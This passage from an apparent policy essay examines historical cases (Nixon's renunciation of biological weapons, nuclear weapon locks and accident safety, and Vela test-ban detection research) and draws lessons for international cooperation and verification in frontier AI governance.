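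Two staffs within the Department of Defense wrote papers for the review and reached opposite conclusions. The Joint Chiefs' staff wanted to keep the biological weapons, while the Office of Systems Analysis, a civilian office under Laird that compared the costs and benefits of weapons, saw little use for them. The department fell behind, and Kissinger moved the deadline from 5 September to 5 October. Laird had sent a memo telling Warren Nutter, the assistant secretary responsible, to consult him while the papers were being written. He added by hand that he had requested the study himself and was "most interested in it", according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

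In August, before the review had finished, Laird halted production of biological agents. The agents decay in storage, and the Army had to replace them every year, at a cost of $800,000 for wheat rust alone, according to the National Security Council staff. Laird's order therefore let the stockpile begin to shrink before Nixon had made a decision.

On 8 October Laird's office bypassed the Joint Chiefs and sent its own recommendations to the review. It wanted to keep a chemical deterrent, destroy the old stocks of mustard gas and phosgene, and limit biological work to defensive research. The other agencies agreed with the biological part. When the review group met on 30 October, only the chiefs wanted to keep the option of biological weapons, and they were arguing against their own secretary. If Laird had held out for a position that the whole department could accept, the chiefs could have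 delayed or weakened the recommendation.

### The case for the weapons and the case against

Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the minutes of the meeting on 18 November at which Nixon heard both sides. Kissinger had reduced the biological question to four options:

1. Keep weapons that kill and weapons that incapacitate.
2. Keep only the weapons that incapacitate.
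3. Keep no weapons, but do research for both attack and defence.
4. Do research for defence only, with just enough offensive work to avoid being surprised by a new technology.

Wheeler argued for keeping the weapons. He said they cost little and might deter a biological attack. He also said that nobody could verify what an enemy had, and that it would be a catastrophe if the United States were attacked and could not respond. Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years. Supporters of the weapons also thought incapacitating agents might help in an amphibious landing.

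The main objection was that biological weapons act too slowly for retaliation. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to appear among the victims and that retaliation would take another two. By then a war between nuclear powers would probably be over. The council's staff had warned in October that the government might never identify the attacker. The weapons' effects were also hard to predict and to confine to the target. Incapacitating agents seemed useful only for a first strike on a poorly defended country that could not retaliate, which most governments would consider illegal.

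Wheeler's own briefing weakened the case. He said the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons. If so, it hardly needed biological weapons for retaliation. Later in the meeting he said the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research programme, which was close to the fourth option.

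Laird also wanted to protect the chemical weapons. He complained that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, and he warned that the country was close to losing its chemical capability. He wanted the government to treat the two separately. The evening before, he had told Kissinger by phone that nobody could support biological warfare, though one could defend biological research.

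Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he cited the "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons, renounced every method of biological warfare and limited biological research to defence. He also promised not to use chemical weapons first, including incapacitating ones, and said he would ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides. It also dropped the phrase "chemical and biological warfare", as Laird had wanted.

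By July 1970 Laird had a plan to destroy the stocks, which included 220 pounds of anthrax. He proposed to halve the biological research budget of about $20 million a year and to transfer the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the civilian health department.

### Toxins

Members of Congress noticed that Nixon had not mentioned toxins in his announcement. Toxins are poisons, such as botulinum, that living organisms make. They do not reproduce or spread from person to person, so their effects resemble those of chemical weapons, but in 1969 the only way to produce them in quantity was to grow the organisms.

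On 29 January 1970, Kissinger's review group considered whether to keep toxins as weapons, keep the right only to toxins made by chemical synthesis, or limit all work to defence. Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, said the military should not give up toxins, because it knew so little about them and they might prove to be its best weapon. Vincent McRae of the White House science office replied that growing toxins would indirectly bring back biological production. Kissinger also saw a problem with a complete ban, because if the government gave up a chemical on the grounds that it occurred in nature, it would have to check the rest of its chemical arsenal for other natural substances.

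On 12 February Laird's deputy, David Packard, came out in favour of research into making toxins synthetically. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep open both synthesis and production from bacteria. Nixon overruled them all and renounced toxin weapons however they were made, which was further than the Pentagon's civilian leaders had asked him to go. He had already publicly renounced biological weapons, and a factory growing botulinum would have made that promise look false.

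### From renunciation to the 1972 convention

The review had considered the British draft from the start of its formal meetings. In notes for the 30 October meeting, which appear in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger's staff pointed out that the United States would be free to support the draft only if its own programme was purely defensive. The group then asked for a specific policy question on the draft, according to a Nixon Library summary (2019). Nobody wanted to accept the text as it stood, partly because it didn't provide for on-site inspection. Nixon endorsed the draft's principles and left the details for later.

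For more than a year little came of this. The Soviet Union and its allies, along with many non-aligned countries, wanted one treaty to cover both chemical and biological weapons, while the United States and Britain wanted to deal with biological weapons separately. But in the spring of 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Negotiators finished the text in September, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons.

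Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped change minds in Moscow by signalling that the United States was ready to negotiate. That is plausible, but about sixteen months passed between the renunciation and the Soviet change of position, and Wright cites no Soviet record connecting them. The effect on Washington is easier to see, because a country that has already decided to destroy its biological weapons gives up little more by signing a ban, even one that nobody can verify. The convention has no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union later violated it in secret.

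### Which explanation fits the documents

The best-supported explanation is that biological weapons had little military value. The council's staff wrote in October that lethal biological weapons had no clearly defined military use, and Wheeler gave way on them in a single meeting. Chemical weapons went through the same review under the same president, and the public was angrier about them, but Vannoy said the chiefs would fight to keep them, and they survived.

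The papers cite the nuclear arsenal as a reason the United States could safely do without biological weapons. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same reasoning applied to chemical weapons, which the United States kept. Kissinger said in October that he found it inconceivable that the United States would rely on chemical weapons if attacked in Western Europe.

A more calculating explanation is that US officials feared the spread of a cheap weapon. Han Swyter, a former adviser at the Department of Defense, argued at a National Academy of Sciences symposium in October 1969 that only rich countries could afford large nuclear and conventional forces. If biological weapons spread, poor countries could acquire great destructive power too, and the United States would lose much of its advantage. Allen and Chan drew a similar lesson from the case, as did some later historians. The argument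 is sound, but there is little evidence that it influenced Nixon. Neither the October staff summary nor Kissinger's list of options includes it among the arguments, although the staff did note that almost any industrial country could make the agents. Officials may have had it in mind without writing it down.

Laird and Kissinger both mentioned public protest at the time as a reason for the review. Protest probably also explains why Nixon announced the decision publicly rather than closing the plant quietly. DuBridge had urged him to publicise any renunciation widely, to overcome public cynicism. On the day of the announcement, the White House chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon wanted his staff to hear that Johnson could not have achieved it. Wright suggests that the decision was partly a compromise with critics, in which Nixon gave up the least useful weapons and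 kept tear gas and herbicides for Vietnam.

Laird's part is clear from the April request, the August halt, the October paper and the telephone calls. It is harder to say whether the programme would have survived without him. The science advisers, the State Department and the arms control agency all came to favour ending it, so another secretary might have reached the same result more slowly. But if the secretary had backed the chiefs, Nixon would have had to overrule a united Pentagon in wartime to end a programme that cost very little.

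The inside explanation therefore holds for the civilians in the Office of the Secretary of Defense but not for the officers. Even for the civilians, it differs somewhat from Allen and Chan's version, which credits formal organisations that have a duty to improve safety. In 1969 the push came from a politician who controlled the budget, expected trouble in Congress and was willing to lose one weapon to save another. Schlosser's account of military resistance fits the chiefs' first position, but the chiefs resisted much less than the officers in his book.

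### Whether AI meets the conditions

Nixon could end the programme without a Soviet commitment to do the same because the United States would be little worse off if Moscow continued. He told the public that the decision left the country no more vulnerable to surprise, which was easy to believe because it had thousands of nuclear weapons. Leaders take the opposite view of frontier AI. A president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" will expect to lose badly by stopping first, and no existing arsenal can provide the advantages that better AI might give a rival in intelligence, cyber defence or scientific research. Companies have their own reasons to continue, because the models are their business.

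Ownership would also make AI development harder to stop. The Army owned the biological weapons laboratory, the plant and the stockpile, so a three-page memorandum was enough to end the programme. Private firms build nearly all frontier AI models, and a president would need new legal powers to stop them. If one company paused voluntarily, the others could continue.

The weapons Nixon gave up were also fairly distinct from what he kept. Laird could separate biological weapons from chemical ones and from vaccines, though it took a second decision to settle where toxins belonged. But a general-purpose AI model needs much the same skill to repair a software vulnerability as to exploit it, so a developer may have to give up the whole product to give up the dangerous part.

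These obstacles are much smaller for some narrow uses of AI. Humans already decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and a military gives up little it wants by keeping them in charge, which may be why the United States and China were able to agree on this in 2024. The obstacles may also be smaller for AI built to design pathogens. The United States has renounced biological weapons, so its armed forces have little to gain from such a system, while a terrorist group or a poor country might gain a great deal. Swyter's argument may fit this case better than it fits the 1969 decision. Governments would still have to avoid restricting medical research, where the same abilities are valuable.

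They would also have to convince others that they had kept their word. Part of Pine Bluff became a civilian toxicology centre in 1971, which outsiders could see for themselves. Deleting a model would not give the same reassurance, because a copy could remain anywhere. Even after Nixon's order, the CIA kept a small supply of biological agents and toxins in violation of the ban, and Senate investigators made this public only in 1975.

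## Whether safety devices or luck prevented an accidental nuclear explosion

No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authorisation. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver's paper from Sandia, adds that there have been numerous accidents and close calls. People often cite the lack of an explosion as proof that the defence establishment made its own weapons safe, but it proves this only if the safety devices, and not chance, prevented one.

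### Why "always" and "never" conflict

The "always/never" dilemma that Schlosser describes is a conflict between reliability and safety, which the Department of Defense treats as different requirements. Engineers ask what has to work when they assess reliability, and how things fail when they assess safety. Safety has to hold in a crash or a fire when nobody is there to intervene, so it depends mostly on passive features.

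Suppose a bomb can explode only if a switch closes. The switch closes 99 times in 100 when ordered to, and by mistake in one crash out of 100. With three such switches in a row, the bomb works about 97 percent of the time instead of 99, but explodes in only one crash in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Officers who expect to fight worry about the lost two percent. Engineers worry that the switches may not fail independently, as the calculation assumes. If the same blow closes all three, the extra switches make the bomb less reliable without making it safer.

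An environmental sensing device is a switch that closes only after the weapon has undergone the physical conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A fall from a truck does not produce these conditions, so the switch stays open. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports that Sandia began work on the devices in 1958 and fitted them to existing weapons between 1959 and 1961. A permissive action link, by contrast, is mainly meant to stop people who have a weapon from using it without authorisation.

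### How the locks were adopted

After 1957 the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its allies' forces to use in a war. American law forbade foreign governments to possess them, and defence officials assured Congress in 1958 that the nuclear parts would be kept separate from the aircraft and missiles. But in 1960 NATO's supreme commander put allied units on alert with complete American weapons already loaded. The Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) reports that on some missiles, American custody depended on an American holding one of the two launch keys.

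Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, later recalled a single young American soldier guarding allied aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs. The committee doubted that the alert arrangements were legal. It accused the Department of Defense of failing to keep Congress informed and called for locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe.

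Agnew brought an early lock to a closed hearing in Washington. In Schlosser's account, two custodians, who each knew only half of a four-digit code, connected a decoder to the weapon and entered the code. The switch inside then took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to open. Sandia first called the devices "prescribed action links" and later changed "prescribed" to "permissive" in the hope of appeasing the military.

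The services and the Joint Chiefs opposed the devices. The chiefs argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness" and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough. A State Department lawyer who read one of their papers in July 1961 found it disturbing. *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (2018), from The President and the Bomb, quotes the lawyer's impression that commanders who thought they were under attack would use the weapons almost automatically, without waiting for the president.

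Marvin Stern, an official in the defence secretary's research office, disagreed with the chiefs. He thought there was a real chance of an accidental explosion and proposed mechanical and electronic locks, according to a commentary reprinted by OpEd News. Kennedy had asked a task force under General Earle Partridge to look into control of the weapons during the Berlin crisis, and that autumn it also said the locks should have priority.

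Kennedy had more leverage than the committee. He stopped sending additional weapons for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In April 1962 he approved more deliveries and ordered an urgent effort to develop the locks. On 6 June he ordered them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units. A memo attached to the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), set out four things a lock might do:

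1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

None of these concerns an accident. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser and the memo's author, thought existing measures gave some protection against a deranged individual. Full protection against seizure would need further work, probably on a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. The cheapest of Wiesner's five programmes cost $2.9 million and covered only the most exposed weapons. Kennedy chose the broadest, which would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

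Wiesner also answered the objection about readiness, saying that the equipment was simple and would not make the weapons less reliable, provided the code arrived. Commanders at any level could hold the code, and in an emergency they could give it to the American custodian on the spot, which would restore the earlier readiness. This met the chiefs' technical objection, but it also meant that how well a lock prevented unauthorised use depended on the rules for handing out the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros until the 1970s. The Air Force denies this.

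The project to fit locks to nuclear weapons received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some short-range weapons still had no locks, and fitting the rest took two more years. In 1981 about half of American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks. The Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, arguing that a submarine might lose contact with Washington just when it needed the code.

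The chiefs' resistance fits Schlosser's explanation much better here than it did over biological weapons. But Congress could not have demanded the locks if the weapons laboratories had not worked out how to build them. Because of the long delay, many weapons had no locks in the 1960s, which makes it hard to credit the locks with the absence of accidental nuclear explosions in that decade.

### The accidents and false alarms

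In 1981 the Department of Defense published summaries of 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Schlosser obtained a Sandia study that used a much broader definition and counted at least 1,200 weapons involved in significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and early 1968. Most of these events were far less dangerous than a plane crash.

The accident that most worried engineers happened on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute, much as it would in an attack, and so went through most of the steps towards exploding, but a single low-voltage switch stayed in the safe position. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, concluded in 1969 that this switch had prevented a catastrophe and that the bomb was not safe enough for aircraft on airborne alert. The second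 bomb's parachute did not open. Investigators found that bomb's switch in the "arm" position, but other parts needed for an explosion had not operated.

The Goldsboro accident shows why it is wrong to multiply the failure rates of separate switches as if they were independent. The break-up of the aircraft alone set off several of the arming steps. The remaining switch worked as designed, so it is misleading to say that only luck saved North Carolina. But a short circuit in the wreckage might have bypassed that switch, and the designers had not done enough to rule that out.

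Two other accidents are better evidence that safety design prevented a nuclear explosion. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs detonated when they hit the ground. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. Plutonium contaminated both sites, but neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. The laboratories had designed these weapons so that a detonation starting at one point in the explosive would not set off a nuclear one, and the design worked in all six bombs whose explosives detonated.

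After Thule, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. Stevens dates the creation of a nuclear weapon design safety group at Sandia to 1968, when the Pentagon also set numerical safety standards for the weapons. The chance of a nuclear explosion had to be less than one in a million in an accident, and less than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Sandia then designed electrical systems that would isolate the arming circuits and stop working early in a fire. The first weapon with the new design entered service in 1977, but only about half of the stockpile had it by 1990. That year a panel of the US Congress recommended "Red Teams", groups of experts who would challenge the design and handling of every weapon. If they could not settle a safety dispute with the designers, they could take it to the secretaries of defence and energy.

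False alarms are a separate danger. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip twice produced false reports of an attack, and bomber crews started their engines. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported that about 150 false alarms over eighteen months had been serious enough for officers to assess them as possible attacks.

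A coded lock does not prevent a launch that the president orders because of a false warning, since the crews would receive the correct code. During the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, independent sensors and officers willing to wait for their readings provided the protection.

### Sagan's argument

The political scientist Scott Sagan used military archives to test two theories about organisations that do dangerous work in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One came from Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that some of these organisations have remarkably few disasters. Leaders in these organisations put safety first and pay for backups. They also train people constantly, let junior staff act on problems and learn from mistakes.

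The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are rare but eventually inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and whose failures spread too fast for anyone to stop. Sagan added that the people in charge may have aims other than safety, and may hide errors to avoid blame.

Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents in the nuclear record, which he had expected to support the optimists. Several happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm spread to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off for what they thought was war. An officer drove onto the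 runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. In the same week, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana worked around the safeguards on new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them sooner.

Sagan's best example is a backup that created a new way for the warning system to go wrong. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 had been watching the early-warning radar there so that, if the base went silent, its crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the radar or communications had failed. But the bomber carried nuclear weapons. If it had crashed into the base and one of them had exploded, Washington would have lost the radar and the backup at the same moment, which would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack.

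La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had described how a few such organisations failed so seldom, and had never claimed that they could avoid failure altogether. Defenders of the nuclear system can also point out that somebody stopped each of Sagan's incidents in time. This is a reasonable answer for the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when the checks worked roughly as planned. It is much weaker for Volk Field, where an officer drove onto the runway although no procedure called for it.

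Their disagreement about learning is easier to test. Sandia learned a great deal from the accidents. Stevens attributes part of the laboratories' sense of responsibility to long careers, and notes that military officers and political appointees usually moved on quickly. The armed services were slower to act. Sandia questioned the safety of bombs on alert aircraft in 1974, yet older bombs stayed in service for many years. An organisation can therefore fail to act on a danger that its own engineers understand.

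### What a clean record can prove

If each of the 32 official accidents had a 2 percent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be about 52 percent (0.98 to the 32nd power). Even a very unsafe stockpile would therefore have been more likely than not to produce this record. At 9 percent per accident, the chance falls to about 5 percent, so the record is fair evidence against a risk that high. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is as low as one in a million would take about three million accidents without an explosion.

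The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence of safety than the number of accidents suggests. In several of the early accidents, the nuclear core was not in the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. The accidents also differed, and a bomb's survival in a fire is little evidence of what would happen to it in a fall.

Weaver describes how engineers at the laboratories combine component tests with computer models and analysis of how the parts could fail. The case for the modern standard rests on this work, since nobody could establish such a small risk by counting accidents. As Perrow argued, the tests can still miss a cause that nobody thought of.

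The record suggests that both safety devices and luck prevented an accidental nuclear explosion. Design prevented one at Palomares, Thule and Goldsboro, though at Goldsboro the margin was one that Sandia's safety staff considered unacceptable. The United States was lucky that the worst accidents did not happen to the weapons with the weakest safety designs, under the conditions most likely to set them off. We cannot say how lucky, because that depends on the chance that a given accident would cause a nuclear explosion, and the record is too short to measure it.

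### Sharing safety technology with rivals

If an accidental explosion in another country could start a war, the United States has reason to make a rival's weapons safer too. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

| Country | Years | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Shared the basic idea of the locks |
| China | 1990–99 | Discussed the locks but did not share them |
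| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Helped to guard nuclear sites but withheld the locks |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Worked with Russian laboratories on more advanced safety and security methods |

Ding's explanation is based on the complexity of the technology. In December 1962 a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, could describe the locks in a public speech because the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the bombs. Later locks were built deep into the weapon. To help another country with these, engineers from both sides would have to discuss how its weapons worked, and each side would risk exposing secrets. They would do this only if they already knew and trusted one another. Hatz applies the same lesson from Ding's cases to cooperation on AI.

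American and Russian weapons scientists built up that trust in the 1990s, when the United States was also helping to dismantle Soviet weapons. China is a more complicated case. Hecker (2026), a former Los Alamos director, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries began to cooperate on civil nuclear science soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. But their weapons laboratories started formal exchanges only in 1994, and these collapsed in 1999 after a congressional inquiry accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Cooperation on civil science did not lead to lasting contact between the weapons scientists who held the relevant secrets.

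Four cases cannot show that trust between engineers was the decisive cause. Washington was on better terms with Moscow in the 1990s than with Beijing after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and better relations could have produced both the contacts and the sharing. In Pakistan, American officials had legal worries about helping a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Ding's account is most convincing on why a willing government may still be unable to help, since engineers cannot build up years of contact during a crisis.

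### An AI counterpart to the locks

Ding's work has prompted proposals for "permissive action links for AI", meaning safety technologies that a developer would want its competitors to use. The nuclear lock suited this purpose unusually well because it didn't make a bomb more powerful, but many AI safety methods also improve the product. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method can make a model follow democratic values or those of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out.

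*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more optimistic. It treats safety research as separate from performance research, so that developers can share their safety work and withhold the rest, and notes that companies already publish tools for testing models and tracing where content came from. That separation holds for some tools but not for safety research in general. A competitor will eagerly adopt a safety method that makes its models more useful, but a leading country has the most reason to keep such methods to itself. It can safely share a method that only adds cost, though the competitor may not use it.

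Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare the risks of cooperating in four areas of research. They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets or let a rival do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They judge that cooperating on protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI is less risky than sharing infrastructure or testing models together.

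The closest thing to a nuclear lock on their list is a common standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Countries could agree on the general cryptographic methods and keep their own implementations secret. If the weights ran only on authorised hardware, a thief could not use a stolen copy. The United States and China would both gain from keeping each other's most dangerous models away from terrorists. But a lock on the weights does not restrict a model that a developer has published for anyone to download. It also does not protect against a model that behaves in a way nobody intended when an authorised user runs it, just as a nuclear lock does not protect against a mistaken order.

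Owners of a safer system may also take more risks with it. RAND reports that Washington withheld the locks from Pakistan partly because officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better. The United States had done something similar when Kennedy resumed weapons deliveries to NATO allies once locks were on the way. For AI, suppose a country shares with a rival a method that halves the chance that a system fails in a military role, and the rival's army then uses the system in three times as many roles. The expected number of failures rises by half. Sharing the method reduces the total risk only if use grows less than safety improves, and nobody can know this in advance.

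RAND also considers the argument that Chinese researchers would soon discover most American safety methods anyway. It answers that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a reason to withhold methods that improve performance, but not methods that only prevent theft or accidents.

American and Chinese AI researchers are in closer contact than nuclear weapons engineers were. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less. Academic contacts may do little to help secure frontier models, because the people who would have to discuss that work at companies that guard their methods closely. Civil nuclear science did similarly little to help the weapons laboratories. Contacts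 can also lapse. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official US-Chinese work on nuclear security, ten years after the two countries opened a joint centre for it outside Beijing. Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026.

RAND suggests beginning with less sensitive subjects, such as how to report AI accidents. China's regulations already require some reporting, and American officials could learn from how it has worked. Sagan's evidence is a reason to ask Chinese officials whether engineers are punished for reporting their own mistakes.

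## Whether military detection research made treaties possible

Locks and safety switches control a country's own weapons. To limit a rival's weapons by treaty, a government usually wants a way to check that the rival complies. The Department of Defense paid for much of the American research on such checks. Tony Tether, who directed DARPA from 2001 to 2009, made the boldest claim for this research when he told Defense Media Network that the United States signed the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere "only because of Vela Hotel". Vela Hotel was a series of satellites that the agency, then called ARPA, developed to detect nuclear explosions.

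The dates do not support Tether's claim, because the first two satellites went into orbit in October 1963, about ten weeks after the treaty was signed. A weaker claim is more plausible: detection research widened the range of agreements that governments could check and were therefore willing to sign.

### Vela

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 stations on land, with some ships, could monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests. American underground tests that autumn showed that this conclusion was too optimistic, because the explosions produced weaker seismic signals than expected and a secret test would be easier to mistake for a small earthquake. The better data made a treaty harder to reach. The Eisenhower administration responded by paying for more research, which ARPA took on in September 1959 under the name Vela.

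According to a history that ARPA commissioned in the 1970s, the agency's budget for fiscal year 1961 was just over $200 million. Judging by its figures for the other large programmes, Vela received between $19 million and about $55 million of this. Vela funded satellites (Vela Hotel), ground instruments for detecting high-altitude explosions (Vela Sierra) and seismology (Vela Uniform).

A nuclear explosion in space gives off X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, which travel a long way because there is no air to absorb them. The first Vela satellites carried detectors for these, according to Sandia News' *Looking back*. Only later ones had optical sensors that could record the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere. In 1963, therefore, the United States watched the atmosphere mainly with an older Air Force network, whose aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test in 1949.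 So military detection research helped with the 1963 treaty, but much of the research that mattered was older than Vela.

Even a good instrument can leave a government unsure whether a nuclear test has taken place. On 22 September 1979, one of the twelve Vela satellites the United States had launched recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that the flash probably did not come from a nuclear test, but many intelligence analysts thought it did.

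Underground explosions were harder to identify. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, because blocks of rock are slipping past each other. For waves of the same strength through the Earth's interior, an earthquake also tends to produce stronger waves along the surface than an explosion does. An event that begins tens of kilometres down must be natural, since nobody can put a bomb that deep.

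Background noise can hide all of these signs in a small event. ARPA therefore put many seismometers in one area and added their signals together. If the noise at each of *n* instruments is independent, this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of the square root of *n*. The array ARPA built in Montana in the mid-1960s had 525 seismometers, so its ratio would ideally be about 23 times that of a single seismometer. The agency also oversaw a worldwide network of standard seismographs, according to DARPA's *Vela*.

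### Seven inspections or three

Seismographs could not distinguish every earthquake from a nuclear test, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some seismic events in the Soviet Union. In 1961 the United States and Britain asked for 20 visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. In July 1962 the Department of Defense announced that, according to early results from Vela, the Soviet Union had far fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than earlier estimates had suggested. The United States reduced its demand in stages, to seven visits a year by early 1963. Khrushchev, who had withdrawn the Soviet offer in late 1961, was by then offering three again.

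Suppose seismographs record 70 ambiguous events in a year and one of them is a secret test. Seven visits to randomly chosen events have a 10 percent chance of inspecting the test, and three visits have a 4 percent chance. If better seismology cuts the ambiguous events to 14, three visits have a 21 percent chance. Research could therefore raise the chance of finding a secret test by more than the four extra visits that the governments were arguing about.

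They did not settle the argument this way. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what this history implies for AI agreements, describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept. Kennedy needed the Senate's votes, and many senators thought seven visits were too few. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed the Americans would agree, and that the Americans had then asked for more.

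The Soviet Union also had a military reason for its reluctance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows that both superpowers had seen inspection as a form of espionage since early in the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA warned that freer inspection would make Soviet cheating harder but would also reveal more American secrets. According to Coe and Vaynman, a top-secret 1963 paper for the US arms control agency judged that Moscow mainly feared inspectors would find targets for a first strike. The Soviet Union had few long-range missiles at the time, and secrecy helped protect them.

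On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests. The treaty signed on 5 August bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other without sending inspectors.

### What the Joint Chiefs received for their support

That spring the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) warned Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that under a complete test ban, the Soviet Union could still develop important weapons through underground tests too small for American instruments to detect. The chiefs did not oppose a fully effective ban in principle but did not expect Moscow to allow the checks such a ban would need.

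The limited ban removed the need for inspectors, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff still disliked it. Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) called such a treaty "militarily disadvantageous" and said that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. The chiefs thought the Soviet Union could conduct some forbidden tests with reasonable confidence that Washington would not detect them or could not prove they had happened. They also doubted that the United States could use ambiguous evidence to justify leaving the treaty.

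Kennedy therefore signed a treaty that his senior officers believed they could not fully check. This counts against the idea that detection research produced the agreement. The science was good enough for Kennedy, who wanted a treaty, but it did not persuade opponents.

The chiefs agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

1. The United States would carry out a comprehensive programme of underground tests.
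2. It would maintain strong weapons laboratories.
3. It would stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere.
4. It would improve its ability to detect violations.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Maxwell Taylor, and the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, set out four necessary steps in letters to Senator Richard Russell on 23 August, according to *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty* in the Congressional Record. In September, Kennedy repeated all four among eight assurances in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963). Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty, 80 to 19.

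The first safeguard had the largest effect. Underground testing increased after the treaty (Gerber 2023, *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*), and the United States carried out about 700 more tests before it stopped in 1992. When President Jimmy Carter's administration considered a complete ban in 1977, the chiefs argued against it, saying that continued underground testing was essential and citing the safeguards they had asked for in return for the partial ban.

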